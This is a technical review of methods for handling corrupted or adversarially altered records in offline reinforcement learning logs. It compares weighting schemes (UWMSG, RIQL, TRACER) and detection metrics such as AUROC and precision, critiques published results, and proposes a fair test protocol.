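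Down-weighting does less harm than removal when a flag is wrong, but it only helps where other records or a prior also affect the estimate. Without the prior, the rare pair's estimate would equal its only reward at any positive weight. A large network can also fit an isolated record after enough updates, so a low weight may only delay the damage from a false record.

Inspection is the only response that adds information, because a reviewer can correct a false reward or confirm a rare but correct one. The drawback is labour, since checking the top 1 per cent of a million records at a minute each takes about 167 hours.

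### Weights that limit influence

Ye and colleagues adapted a method called uncertainty weighting from online learning, where the learner collects its own data. They fit the value function by weighted least squares, and record i gets the weight 1/σᵢ², where

σᵢ² = max(1, uncertaintyᵢ / α)

The constant α sets how much uncertainty a record can have before it loses weight. To define the uncertainty, take two candidate value functions, f and f′, and write z for a state-action pair:

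uncertaintyᵢ = largest value of |f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ)| / √(λ + sum over j of (f(zⱼ) − f′(zⱼ))² / σⱼ²)

The numerator is the difference between the two functions at record i, and the denominator measures their difference across the whole log. λ is a small positive constant. The uncertainty is high if two functions can nearly agree on the rest of the log and still differ at this record.

The weights appear on both sides of the definition, so Ye and colleagues compute them iteratively. They set every σ² to 1, compute the uncertainties, update every σ², and repeat until no σ² more than doubles in a round. They prove that this procedure stops and that the final σ² values are within a factor of two of what the formula requires.

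Suppose estimates can differ by at most 1, λ is 1 and α is 0.2. The common pair's uncertainty is 1/√(1 + 99) = 0.1. Dividing by α gives 0.5, which is below 1, so its σ² stays at 1. The rare pair's uncertainty is 1/√2 = 0.71, which gives a σ² of 3.5. The second round uses that σ² in the denominator and gives the rare pair an uncertainty of 0.88 and a σ² of 4.4. This is less than double 3.5, so the procedure stops, and the rare record's weight is 1/4.4 = 0.23.

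Because these weights ignore the recorded rewards, all ten false records keep their full weight, while the correct record of the rare pair loses three quarters of its weight. The weights only limit the damage a record could do if it were bad. In the previous section's Bayesian regression, a false reward at the rare pair with full weight would shift the estimate by half of the reward's error. With a weight of 0.23, it would shift the estimate by only 18 per cent of the error.

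### Why the weights bound the harm

The proof concerns the fitted function's total squared error relative to the true function. In ordinary least squares, corruption adds at most twice the sum, over all records, of each record's error times its corruption. Errors can be as large as 1, so this sum can be as large as the whole corruption budget ζ. An adversary does the most damage by corrupting records where the errors are large, and these tend to be rare records.

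Weighting changes this in three steps:

1. Let L be the total weighted squared error. The fitted and true functions are one possible choice of f and f′, so the error at record i is at most uncertaintyᵢ · √(λ + L).
2. The weight divides this error by σᵢ², which is at least uncertaintyᵢ / 2α. The uncertainty cancels, leaving at most 2α√(λ + L) for every record.
3. Multiplying by each record's corruption and adding up gives at most 2αζ√(λ + L), however the adversary spreads the budget.

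Solving for √L gives a bound of about αζ + √(ln N), where N measures how many different functions the model can represent. Without weights, the bound is about √(ζ + ln N). If √(ln N) is 3 and α is 3/ζ, the weighted bound is 6 for a budget of 100 and also for a budget of 10,000. The unweighted bound rises from about 10 to 100. (These figures ignore constant factors.)

With the larger budget, a smaller α reduces the weight of more records, so the log provides less information. This weakens the final guarantee for the policy by adding a loss proportional to ζ/n for n episodes. The guarantee is still better than an earlier one by Zhang and colleagues for linear problems, where the added loss grows with √(ζ/n). At a corruption of 0.01 per episode, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.1 before constants, although the analyses make different assumptions about when the corruption happens.

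Choosing α this way requires knowing ζ. Ye and colleagues suggest α proportional to 1/√n as a default. In the online setting, this choice keeps the loss at the same order as with clean data for corruption budgets up to about √n, which is 100 for 10,000 episodes. The RIQL protocol corrupts far more than that, changing 30 per cent of the records.

### UWMSG

The practical version, UWMSG (Uncertainty Weighted MSG), replaces the theoretical uncertainty with the standard deviation of ten critics. The weight is

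1 / max(standard deviation, 1)

The two records from the first ensemble example, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 20.6, would get weights of 0.71 and 0.05. The rest of the method is the same as in MSG, including the independent targets and the penalty for uncertain actions. MSG is therefore UWMSG with every weight set to 1, so comparing the two directly tests the weighting.

Ye and colleagues corrupted rewards or next states in logs of three simulated robots, either randomly or adversarially. UWMSG did better than MSG in all twelve settings, and its average return was 104 per cent higher. However, Halfcheetah, whose returns are much larger than the other robots', accounts for two thirds of that gain. The improvement was 195 per cent on Halfcheetah, 81 per cent on Walker2d and 29 per cent on Hopper. Results varied widely between runs. On Walker2d with randomly corrupted next states, for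 example, UWMSG averaged 2,279 and MSG 2,123, with standard deviations of 706 and 822.

A wider comparison in the TRACER paper gives a less favourable picture. It follows the RIQL protocol, with scores scaled so that 100 is expert performance. For random corruption, the averages over the three robots were:

| Corrupted element | MSG | UWMSG |
|---|---|---|
| State | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| Action | 38.3 | 47.0 |
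| Reward | 20.3 | 52.8 |
| Next state | 7.2 | 3.1 |

Weighting helped mostly with false rewards. It did not help with false next states, although it had helped with them in the tests by Ye and colleagues. One possible reason is that false next states produce extreme targets, and a weight based on the critics' disagreement does not limit an extreme target when the critics agree on it.

### RIQL's Huber loss and low quantile

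RIQL addresses extreme targets through the loss. For a residual x and a threshold δ, its version of the Huber loss is

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

With δ = 1, the Huber loss gives a residual of 30 the same size gradient as a residual of 1, as if a squared-error loss had given that record a weight of 1/30. In effect, it reduces the weight of records with large residuals and recalculates that weight at every update. This requires a suitable δ but no separate detector.

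In the RIQL paper, Yang and colleagues prove that this loss recovers the correct values as the log grows, even if the errors in the targets have infinite variance. The proof assumes that these errors average zero. Random noise may roughly satisfy this, but reversed rewards and adversarially chosen next states do not, because they push the targets in one direction.

Huber loss with a fixed threshold can also distort estimates from correct data. Suppose an action's reward is correctly recorded as 1 in 89 records and 30 in ten. The average is 3.9, but the Huber estimate with δ = 1 is 1.1, which almost ignores the ten rewards of 30.

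RIQL also uses disagreement between critics. It replaces the usual value estimate with a low quantile of the critics' estimates, which affects training in two places. The state's value is learned from the lower number, and the policy copies the logged action with a weight that depends on the lower number's advantage:

weight = exp(β · (low quantile − value of the state))

In the ensemble example, the low quantile was 1 below the mean for the first record and 12 below for the second. With β = 0.1 and the state's value held fixed, these gaps multiply the records' weights by 0.90 and 0.30, respectively.

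The quantile is meant to address a problem with the more common practice of taking the lower of two critics' estimates. In most tests, this practice made IQL more robust than using a single critic, but with corrupted next states it kept lowering the estimates until they diverged to large negative values. A quantile across more critics is less extreme than the minimum.

The third change in RIQL is to rescale every state reading to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues removed each change in turn and tested the result on logs with all four elements corrupted at 20 per cent each. Every removal lowered the average score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. RIQL's lead over IQL was largest for corrupted next states, where RIQL averaged 57.6 over the three robots and IQL 18.6 with random corruption, and 54.0 and 9.3 with adversarial corruption. Most of RIQL's advantage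 therefore seems to come from limiting large errors, and less from the critics' disagreement.

### TRACER's entropy weight

TRACER keeps the Huber loss and the low quantile, and adds return distributions, the variational loss and a weight based on entropy:

weight = 1 / exp(entropy score)

Scores of 1.08 and 2.17 give weights of 0.34 and 0.11. Under the printed formula, these scores correspond to ranges of 10 and 20 in the predicted returns.

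Dividing the scores by the batch's mean predicted return, as Yang and colleagues do, changes the weights considerably. With 32 evenly spaced quantile levels, the printed formula then gives

weight ≈ exp(−0.108 · range / batch mean)

If the batch mean is 100, ranges of 10 and 20 give weights of 0.99 and 0.98. A record's range would have to be 6.4 times the batch mean to halve its weight. If the code follows the printed formulas, the weights probably differ very little when predicted returns are well above zero.

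According to the paper, the entropy weight multiplies only the variational loss, not the main quantile loss that fits the critics to their targets. A false reward with a high score would therefore still enter the main loss at full weight, limited only by the Huber threshold. The released code may apply the weight to other losses too, so anyone reproducing TRACER should check. An implementation should also treat the weight as a constant when computing gradients. Otherwise, the critics could reduce a positive loss by predicting wider distributions.

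### Comparing the returns

The TRACER paper compares these methods on the three robots. In the table below, each of the first two columns is an average over twelve tests that corrupt one element each. The last column is an average over six tests that corrupt all four elements, some randomly and some adversarially.

| Method | Random | Adversarial | All four elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 20.5 | 16.0 |
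| MSG | 17.0 | 13.7 | 7.5 |
| UWMSG | 27.5 | 17.5 | 7.1 |
| IQL | 43.6 | 33.1 | 18.3 |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 56.2 | 20.3 |
| TRACER | 61.1 | 58.1 | 24.5 |

The underlying method matters more than the weighting. Ordinary IQL does better than UWMSG in every column, although it has no mechanism for handling corrupted records. When all four elements are corrupted, behaviour cloning scores more than twice as high as UWMSG, and the uncertainty weights do not improve on MSG.

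TRACER's lead over RIQL is 1.1 and 1.9 points in the first two columns. The TRACER paper reports 18 wins in the 24 single-element tests, but two of these are ties. With corrupted states or actions, TRACER won ten tests and tied two, with an average lead of 3.3 points. With corrupted rewards or next states, it won six and lost six, and scored slightly lower on average. TRACER's lead in the single-element tests is therefore hard to attribute to better handling of false targets.

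These small differences are also less certain than they look in the table. Repeated tests of RIQL can differ by about 20 points, so a lead of one or two points means little. The RIQL scores in the table match those in the original RIQL paper to the decimal, so the TRACER group probably copied them instead of running RIQL again. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reran RIQL with the public code and three random seeds. RIQL scored 41.9 instead of the published 70.0 with adversarial states on Walker2d, and 44.1 instead of 62.4 with random states on Hopper.

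The results with all four elements corrupted give TRACER a stronger case. On Hopper, the scores depended on the share of corrupted records:

| Records with at least one false element | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 43.9 | 79.6 |
| 59% | 55.9 | 64.0 |
| 76% | 22.5 | 28.8 |
| 87% | 21.6 | 25.9 |
| 94% | 15.6 | 19.7 |

TRACER led at every level, but by only about 4 to 8 points once most records were corrupted. RIQL scored lower at 34 per cent corruption than at 59 per cent, which again suggests substantial noise. In another test, Yang and colleagues used logs that mix average and expert behaviour, and TRACER's lead was much larger, at 55.5 against 3.9 on Hopper and 47.0 against 23.6 on Walker2d.

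### How much the entropy weight contributes

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the entropy weight, because TRACER differs from RIQL in several ways. Yang and colleagues came closer with two ablations, which removed parts of TRACER. In the first, they trained TRACER on logs with all four elements corrupted, both with and without the entropy weight. The weighted version had better learning curves, but the paper has no table of final scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

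The second ablation compared TRACER with a version of RIQL that learns return distributions but has no variational loss. TRACER did better on Walker2d with random corruption of all four elements. Removing the variational loss also removes the weight that multiplies it, so the result supports the loss and weight together but cannot show what either contributes alone.

Changing the Huber threshold had a large effect on TRACER's score. In a tuning test on Hopper with reversed rewards, TRACER scored 51.3 with a threshold of 1, 61.3 with 0.1 and 82.2 with 0.01. The test used only two seeds, but a 31-point range from one setting makes it hard to attribute TRACER's results to its detection of corrupted records. A more convincing test would compare three versions with the same tuned threshold: one with the entropy weights, one without them, and one with the same weights shuffled among the records.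 If the shuffled weights worked as well as the original ones, the benefit could not come from identifying bad data.

### The cost of discounting rare records

Average returns can hide the cost of treating a correct record as suspicious. Suppose a hospital log contains thousands of records of a standard treatment with a value of 5, and four correct records of an uncommon treatment with a reward of 10. Before seeing those four, the model expects 5 for the uncommon treatment as well, with a variance of 1. The noise variance is also 1. A cautious policy compares treatments by the estimate minus two standard deviations:

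| Weight of the four records | Estimate | Standard deviation | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.45 | 8.1 |
| 0.05 | 5.8 | 0.91 | 4.0 |
| 0 (removed) | 5.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

The policy chooses the better treatment when the four records have full weight, but at a weight of 0.05 it chooses the standard one, whose cautious value is almost exactly 5. The four records are penalized twice for being rare, because the lower weight pulls the estimate towards the prior and raises the uncertainty that the policy subtracts. UWMSG combines weights and pessimism in the same way, so it can also reject a good action that is uncommon in the data.

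Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the consequences of the opposite mistake, keeping false records at full weight. If the four records were false and the uncommon treatment were dangerous, the low weight would have prevented harm. The log does not contain enough information to determine which case applies. Rare records with high predicted value are therefore worth inspecting, even if the score is poor at identifying corruption, because they are the most likely to change the policy.

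Other methods favour uncertain records instead of down-weighting them. In active learning, a model usually selects the cases it is most uncertain about for a person to label. In prioritized replay, a learner revisits some stored transitions more often than others. The 2025 method *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* gives priority to uncertain transitions, whereas UWMSG would reduce their weight.

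The common form of prioritized replay selects transitions by the size of their residuals, which conflicts directly with down-weighting samples that have large residuals. At the common pair, the false rewards have residuals of about 28 and the correct ones about 3. Replay in proportion to these residuals would revisit each false reward about nine times as often as each correct one, whereas the Huber loss would give each false reward about a ninth of the weight of a correct one.

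The two approaches suit different situations. Focusing on uncertain cases brings new information in active learning, which obtains a new label, and in online learning, where the learner can try the action again. With a fixed log, replaying a record only repeats the same number, and if that number is false, replaying it more often increases the damage. Offline, it makes more sense to favour uncertain records when choosing what to inspect than when choosing what to train on.

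### Robustness without identifying samples

Several methods from 2025 avoid judging individual records. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* points out that uncertainty-based methods assume corrupted data produces high uncertainty, which may not always be true. It instead changes the optimizer to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM first moves the network's weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original weights.

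This procedure favours flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. For example, the losses 50w² and 0.5w² both have a minimum of zero at w = 0. Moving w by 0.1 raises the first to 0.5 but the second to only 0.005. The paper's hypothesis is that corrupted data create sharp minima, which a standard optimizer may settle into. The procedure requires a second gradient computation at each update.

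The tests corrupted either states alone or a mixture of states, actions and rewards. Applying SAM to the network for the state's value gave these averages:

| Method | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 22.5 |
| IQL with SAM | 44.4 | 36.0 |
| RIQL | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| RIQL with SAM | 39.5 | 40.1 |

IQL improved in all twelve settings, but RIQL improved in only eight and lost more than ten points in one of the others. The experimenters chose the distance of the first step separately for each robot, algorithm and type of corruption. Someone with a real log would not know whether its corruption was random or adversarial, so they might see somewhat smaller gains.

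RIQL had no advantage over IQL under random corruption. These tests left out corrupted next states, where the Huber loss helped most in the original results.

*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* studies systems that keep learning from live experience. It reports that corruption makes the policy heavy-tailed, meaning that many poor actions keep a small probability, and that this effect is stronger with RIQL than with IQL. These actions matter little if the system always takes the most probable action, but they waste time when it samples actions to explore.

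RPEX keeps the offline policy fixed and trains a second one. Each policy suggests an action, and the system chooses between them at random, favouring the one with the higher estimated value. RPEX adds a term based on the action's advantage divided by its probability under the policy that suggested it. An advantage of −2 gives −4 for an action with probability 0.5 but −200 for one with probability 0.01, so the system becomes much less likely to take poor actions that its policies already rarely suggest. The paper reports an improvement of about 13.6 per cent over the same approach without this term. RPEX still depends on the estimated values, so the term would also suppress a good action that corruption made look bad.

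Another option is to repair the data. ADG, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy data into clean data in small steps. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* describes ADG as a computationally intensive attempt to recover the clean data from the corrupted log before reinforcement learning begins.

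Repairing a flagged record could preserve information that removal discards, such as the three correct elements of a record whose fourth is wrong. But a repair model learns from the same log, so it may change a rare but accurate record to resemble the majority, or reproduce an error that appears across a whole hospital ward. Keeping the original log and marking every changed value would at least let someone check the repairs.

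## Measuring how well a score separates corrupted from clean data

Higher returns do not prove that a method found the corrupted records. For example, *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports that IQL's returns rose after a change of optimizer, and the optimizer does not score records.

Good detection can also fail to raise returns, so poor returns don't prove that a detector is poor. In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) deleted exactly the corrupted samples from logs of simulated robots, as a perfect detector would. The offline methods they tested still did not fully recover their clean-data scores, especially on logs cut to a tenth of their size. Methods that learn from whole sequences suffered most, because the deletions left gaps.

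A direct test requires knowing which records are corrupted, so the tester corrupts part of a clean log and keeps a list of the changed records. The tester then trains the critics without access to the list and compares every record's score with it. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) measures precision and recall on planted errors in image labels, and separately reports test error after removing the flagged images as an indirect measure.

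### AUROC, precision and recall

Suppose three corrupted records score 9, 6 and 2, and four clean ones score 7, 4, 3 and 1. The corrupted record scores higher in eight of the twelve possible pairs of one corrupted and one clean record. The AUROC is this share, 8/12 or about 0.67. It is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted record scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so ranking the records at random gives 0.5 on average. An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank clean records as more suspicious.

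AUROC summarises the whole ranking, while precision and recall depend on the chosen threshold. A threshold of 5 flags the records with scores of 9, 7 and 6. Two of these are corrupted, so the precision is 67 per cent. There are three corrupted records in total, so the recall is also 67 per cent. Raising the threshold to 8 increases the precision to 100 per cent and lowers the recall to 33 per cent.

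### TRACER's test

In the TRACER paper, Yang and colleagues tested the entropy score with hidden labels. They trained for 3,000 epochs on logs with all four elements corrupted and ran an evaluation every 50 epochs. Each evaluation drew 500 batches of 32 clean and 32 corrupted records. They counted the batches in which the corrupted records had higher average entropy than the clean ones. They repeated the test with three seeds.

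The TRACER paper plots the counts as curves and describes an "oscillating upward trend", but does not give the numbers. Corrupted records also tended to have higher entropy when TRACER trained without the entropy weights, so the weighting alone did not create the difference.

Some of the oscillation is due to chance. If corrupted records had the higher average in 70 per cent of all possible batches, the count would typically differ from 350 out of 500 by about 10 from one evaluation to the next. Larger swings would mean that the score itself changes during training, so the result would depend on when someone uses the score.

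### What averaging hides

Comparing averages of 32 records is much easier than comparing single records. Suppose that clean and corrupted scores both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, that the scores are independent, and that the corrupted mean is higher by d. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2. The difference between two averages of 32 has a standard deviation of only √(2/32), or 0.25. Therefore

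AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

share of batches won = Φ(d / 0.25)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The same separation d gives very different numbers for the two measures:

| Batches in which the corrupted average is higher | d | AUROC for single records |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 0.66 |

A detector that ranks a corrupted record above a clean one only 59 per cent of the time would still give the corrupted records a higher average score in about 450 of 500 batches. The batch test also can't distinguish good detectors from excellent ones. With an AUROC of 0.75, the corrupted average would be lower in only about one batch in 15,000, so detectors with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.99 would both probably score 500 out of 500.

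The conversion fails if the scores are far from bell-shaped. Suppose that a tenth of the corrupted records score 10 standard deviations higher than usual and the rest look like clean ones. The corrupted records would have the higher average score in about 97 per cent of batches, which the formula converts to an AUROC of 0.63, but the true AUROC is 0.55. The detector could still be very useful, because nearly all of its highest scores belong to corrupted records. TRACER's printed score grows with the range of the predicted returns, so it might well produce a few such extreme values.

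The batch counts therefore support the claim that corrupted records have higher entropy on average, but not the stronger claim that entropy can identify individual corrupted records. Yang and colleagues computed each record's entropy before averaging, so they could have calculated the AUROC from the same runs.

### The effect of rare corruption

TRACER's evaluation batches are half corrupted. A real log may contain far fewer corrupted records, which lowers the precision of any detector. If a share c of the records is corrupted and the threshold flags 5 per cent of the clean ones, then

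precision = c · recall / (c · recall + (1 − c) · 0.05)

For the next table, we again assume bell-shaped scores. AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.92 correspond to separations of 0.32 and 2 standard deviations, respectively.

| AUROC | Recall | Precision if 30% are corrupted | Precision if 1% are corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 9% | 44% | 2% |
| 0.72 | 21% | 64% | 4% |
| 0.92 | 64% | 85% | 11% |

In a log of a million records, of which 10,000 are corrupted, the threshold flags 49,500 clean records regardless of the AUROC. With an AUROC of 0.59, it also catches about 930 corrupted records, so a reviewer would have to inspect about 54 flagged records to find one that is corrupted. With an AUROC of 0.92, it catches about 6,400, and the reviewer would have to inspect about nine. Manual review may be worthwhile at that rate, but automatic removal would be much harder to justify because 89 per cent of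 the deleted records would be clean.

Tests on image labels are consistent with this arithmetic. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, every method did worst on two datasets with many classes and few wrong labels.

For this reason, researchers often report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision at every level of recall. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument that AUPRC is more informative than AUROC when errors are rare. It also reports lift, which is the precision among the highest-scoring records divided by the share of errors in the whole dataset. In the last column of the table, the lift is about 1.8 for the weakest detector and 11 for the strongest.

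AUPRC should be reported with the share of corrupted records, because a random ranking has an AUPRC equal to that share. If each of the four elements in a record is independently corrupted 30 per cent of the time, a random ranking has an AUPRC of about 0.76.

### A per-record detector from 2025

ADG scores individual records in an offline log, but it uses neither ensemble disagreement nor entropy. Liu and colleagues train its diffusion model to estimate the noise in stretches of 11 consecutive steps. They train only at fairly high levels of added noise, from level 30 out of 100 upwards, which largely hide the difference between clean and corrupted records. The model then estimates the noise in each original record from the 11-step stretch centred on it. The record's score is the squared size of that estimate.

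Liu and colleagues derive how much higher the average score should be for corrupted records:

(corrupted average − clean average) / clean average = ι² · ᾱ / ((1 − ᾱ) · σ²)

Here ι is the size of the corruption, ᾱ is the share of the original signal's variance that remains at the chosen noise level, and σ² is the variance of the model's own errors. If ι² is 1/3, ᾱ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.1, the ratio is 3.3, so corrupted records score 4.3 times as high as clean ones on average.

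This again compares averages, so it does not determine how much the scores overlap. If the corruption and the model's errors are both independent Gaussian noise, as the derivation assumes, the AUROC is 0.71 for a record with one reading and 0.99 for a record with 11, because combining errors from more readings gives a more reliable signal. A detector may therefore work well on corrupted states but much less well on a corrupted reward, which is a single number, even when the corruption is equally large in each dimension.

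For nine datasets, Liu and colleagues plot the scores of clean and corrupted records and find that the distributions differ clearly. They also plot the share of corrupted records that the detector misses, but they don't report an AUROC for detection. A detector trained with the ordinary diffusion loss found some corruption at first, then quickly overfitted the corrupted records. This supports the earlier concern that a model can memorize the records it is supposed to flag.

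Detection improved considerably when the model could use three steps on either side instead of none. The detector therefore seems to rely on sudden jumps between neighbouring steps, which the planted noise creates. Slow sensor drift produces no such jumps, so it would probably be harder to detect.

### Unusual behaviour during operation

Two benchmarks from 2026 report AUROCs for ensemble disagreement in reinforcement learning, but for a different task. They look for faults that occur while a system is running, after the detector has learned from normal data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) fits each detector to 30 clean trajectories of a simulated lunar lander, then tests it on 20 trajectories for each of nine faults, such as noisy readings, delayed observations and a stuck actuator. Each fault begins a third of the way through the trajectory. The mean AUROCs include:

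| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| PEDM, based on a learned model of how states change | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 |

Ensemble disagreement separated corrupted from clean data better than chance, but no better than a density estimate, which only measures how common a reading is. It did much worse than the two best detectors.

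The AUROC varies widely between faults, which the average doesn't show. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ensemble disagreement had an AUROC of 0.512 for a fault that changed the effect of actions on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum. For faults that broke the usual correlations between a robot's readings, the AUROC was 0.835 on HalfCheetah and 0.776 on Ant. These higher values fit the earlier leverage example with two inconsistent readings.

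These numbers probably overstate how well a score would find corrupted training data. The benchmark detectors learn from clean trajectories, whereas a critic trained on a corrupted log has already fitted the errors. The benchmarks also change only what the system observes or how it moves, so they don't test whether a score can detect false rewards.

### Finding wrong numbers and labels

Research on wrong labels in ordinary datasets offers more direct comparisons. The closest case to a value function is regression, where the model predicts a number. *Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via any Regression Model* (2023) presents a method for finding incorrect recorded numbers. It rescales the residual to account for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, using either the arithmetic or the geometric mean of the two. In a synthetic example with 27 errors, the plain residual found 6 and the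 arithmetic-mean version found 19.

High uncertainty makes a large residual less suspicious here, as it does when a target's distance from the critics' mean is divided by the critics' standard deviation. TRACER and UWMSG instead treat high uncertainty as a reason to suspect the record. One synthetic example does not show which approach is better for value functions, but it is a good reason to include a rescaled residual in any comparison.

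The type of error planted can also change the results. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* tested three kinds of error in images where every pixel has a label. Swapped classes were much easier to detect than the other two kinds, and shifted outlines were the hardest. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) compares detectors on both completely random label errors and more realistic ones produced by imperfect labelling rules. Offline reinforcement learning needs a similar comparison, since an error in every record from one hospital ward is very different from independent noise.

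*AQuA* (2023) is a benchmarking tool that automates such comparisons. It adds errors to a labelled dataset, runs a detector, removes the flagged examples and trains a new model. It includes four label-error detectors for classification. A version for transitions would also have to track which of a transition's four elements is false.

### A test protocol

A fair test of a score for corrupted transitions could follow these steps:

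1. **Plant known corruption.** Start from a trusted log and keep the labels hidden until the scores are final. Change both copies of a state reading, or a simple comparison of neighbouring records will reveal the error. Test several shares of corruption, including 1 per cent.
2. **Hold coverage equal.** Compare corrupted and clean records whose original state-action pairs are equally common in the log.
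3. **Include simple baselines.** Compute the residual, the residual from critics that did not train on the record, a density estimate and a range check for every record.
4. **Report each kind of corruption separately.** Give the AUROC, and the precision and recall at a threshold fixed in advance, for states, actions, rewards and next states.
5. **Repeat the whole test.** Use new random seeds both for choosing the corrupted records and for training the critics.

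Equal coverage matters because uncertainty scores respond to rarity. Suppose 50 of 100 records are rare and 50 are common, and a score depends only on rarity. If 30 of the rare records and 10 of the common ones are corrupted, the AUROC is 0.71, even though the score doesn't measure corruption. The AUROC is 0.5 within each group. Randomly choosing which records to corrupt avoids most of this problem, but corrupting a whole ward or sensor may not.

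Matching should use the original pair, from before the corruption. A false dose of 50 mg may be rare because it is false, so matching on the corrupted value would remove a legitimate signal. A more direct comparison is to train one ensemble on the clean log and another on the corrupted log, then measure how much the score of each changed record rises.

Simple baselines can detect corrupted data well without training any model. For example, if correct rewards are spread evenly between −3 and 3, ranking records by the absolute size of the reward detects the RIQL protocol's random rewards with an AUROC of 0.95. An entropy score with an AUROC of 0.90 would look impressive alone, but it would be worse than this baseline.

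The critics must also train on the corrupted log. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) tests its detectors with models trained on the original labels and with models trained with 20 per cent of the labels corrupted. Only the second case resembles a real search, where nobody has a clean version of the data.

Testers should decide in advance when in training to compute the score. Evaluating every 50 epochs gives 60 results over 3,000 epochs, and reporting only the best would exaggerate the accuracy. Testers should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes, because neighbouring transitions are too similar to count as independent evidence.

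### Setting a threshold without labels

A good ranking can still lead to poor decisions if the threshold is wrong. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) compares its method, ALED, with confident learning, a common method that sets its own thresholds. The two often had similar AUPRCs, but at those thresholds confident learning found only 42.3 per cent of the wrong labels in PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays.

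ADG rescales its scores to between 0 and 1 and flags records above 0.20. On the Walker2d log, this threshold gave the best returns and the smallest difference between the repaired log and the clean one. Someone with a real corrupted log cannot repeat that check, because it requires the clean log.

When scores are rescaled, a single record can also change which other records a fixed threshold flags. If the scores run from 1 to 10 and the rescaling uses the lowest and highest, a threshold of 0.20 flags every score above 2.8. Adding one record with a score of 100 would raise that cut-off to 20.8, so none of the earlier records would be flagged.

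The simplest alternative is to set the threshold by how many records reviewers have time to inspect. If they have time for 5,000, they can inspect the 5,000 with the highest scores. This requires no estimate of the corrupted share, and reviewers can calculate the precision from what they find.

Trusted records make it possible to control the false alarm rate. Suppose a hospital has checked 2,000 records against the original charts. The critics should train without these records, and the threshold can then be the score that only 5 per cent of them exceed. If this threshold flags 8 per cent of the rest of the log, clean records should account for at most 5 of those 8 percentage points, so at least about three eighths of the flagged records are corrupted. The estimate holds only if the trusted records are typical of the clean ones in the log.

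One can estimate recall by planting extra errors in the real log. For example, one could corrupt 1,000 more records in a log of a million, retrain the critics, and choose the threshold that catches 800 of those records. But this estimates recall only for errors that resemble the planted ones. If the planted errors are random rewards, the chosen threshold may miss almost all rewards that are consistently biased.

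Inspecting random samples from both sides of the threshold can measure the real errors. Suppose a threshold flags 50,000 of a million records. Reviewers check 200 of the flagged records and find 60 errors, then check 500 of the others and find 5:

| Group | Records | Errors in the sample | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 60 of 200 | 15,000 |
| Not flagged | 950,000 | 5 of 500 | 9,500 |

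The estimated precision is 30 per cent and recall is 15,000/24,500, or 61 per cent. The recall estimate is uncertain because it depends on only five errors in the second sample. Chance variation in that count alone means recall could be anywhere from about 40 to 83 per cent. When corruption is rare, most of the inspection effort therefore has to go into records the detector did not flag.

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports recall on two large sets of reviews without a full count of the wrong labels, because paying people to check every label was too expensive. It assumes that 5 per cent were wrong, which is 1,250 errors in a set of 25,000. If the true share were 10 per cent, the same number of correct detections would give half the stated recall.

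## Telling adversarial corruption from random noise

So far, this report has treated random and adversarial corruption as one class, which the detector should rank above clean records. Someone who finds corrupted records usually also wants to know whether a person planted them, because the two cases need different responses. A failing sensor needs repair, whereas tampering calls for an investigation, and the attacker may later plant records that the detector misses.

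There are three questions to keep apart: whether a record is corrupted, whether the corruption is adversarial or random, and whether either answer holds up when the attacker knows how the detector works. A good result on one question doesn't imply a good result on the others. Suppose that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for clean records and 1 for randomly corrupted ones. The AUROCs then depend on where the adversarial records fall:

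| Mean score of adversarial records | Random against clean | Adversarial against clean | Adversarial against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

If adversarial records have a mean score of 1, the score detects both kinds of corruption equally well but does not distinguish between them. If their mean is −1, they look cleaner than the clean records. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds of corrupted records would then give an AUROC of 0.50 against clean data, and the score would appear useless even though it responds to both.

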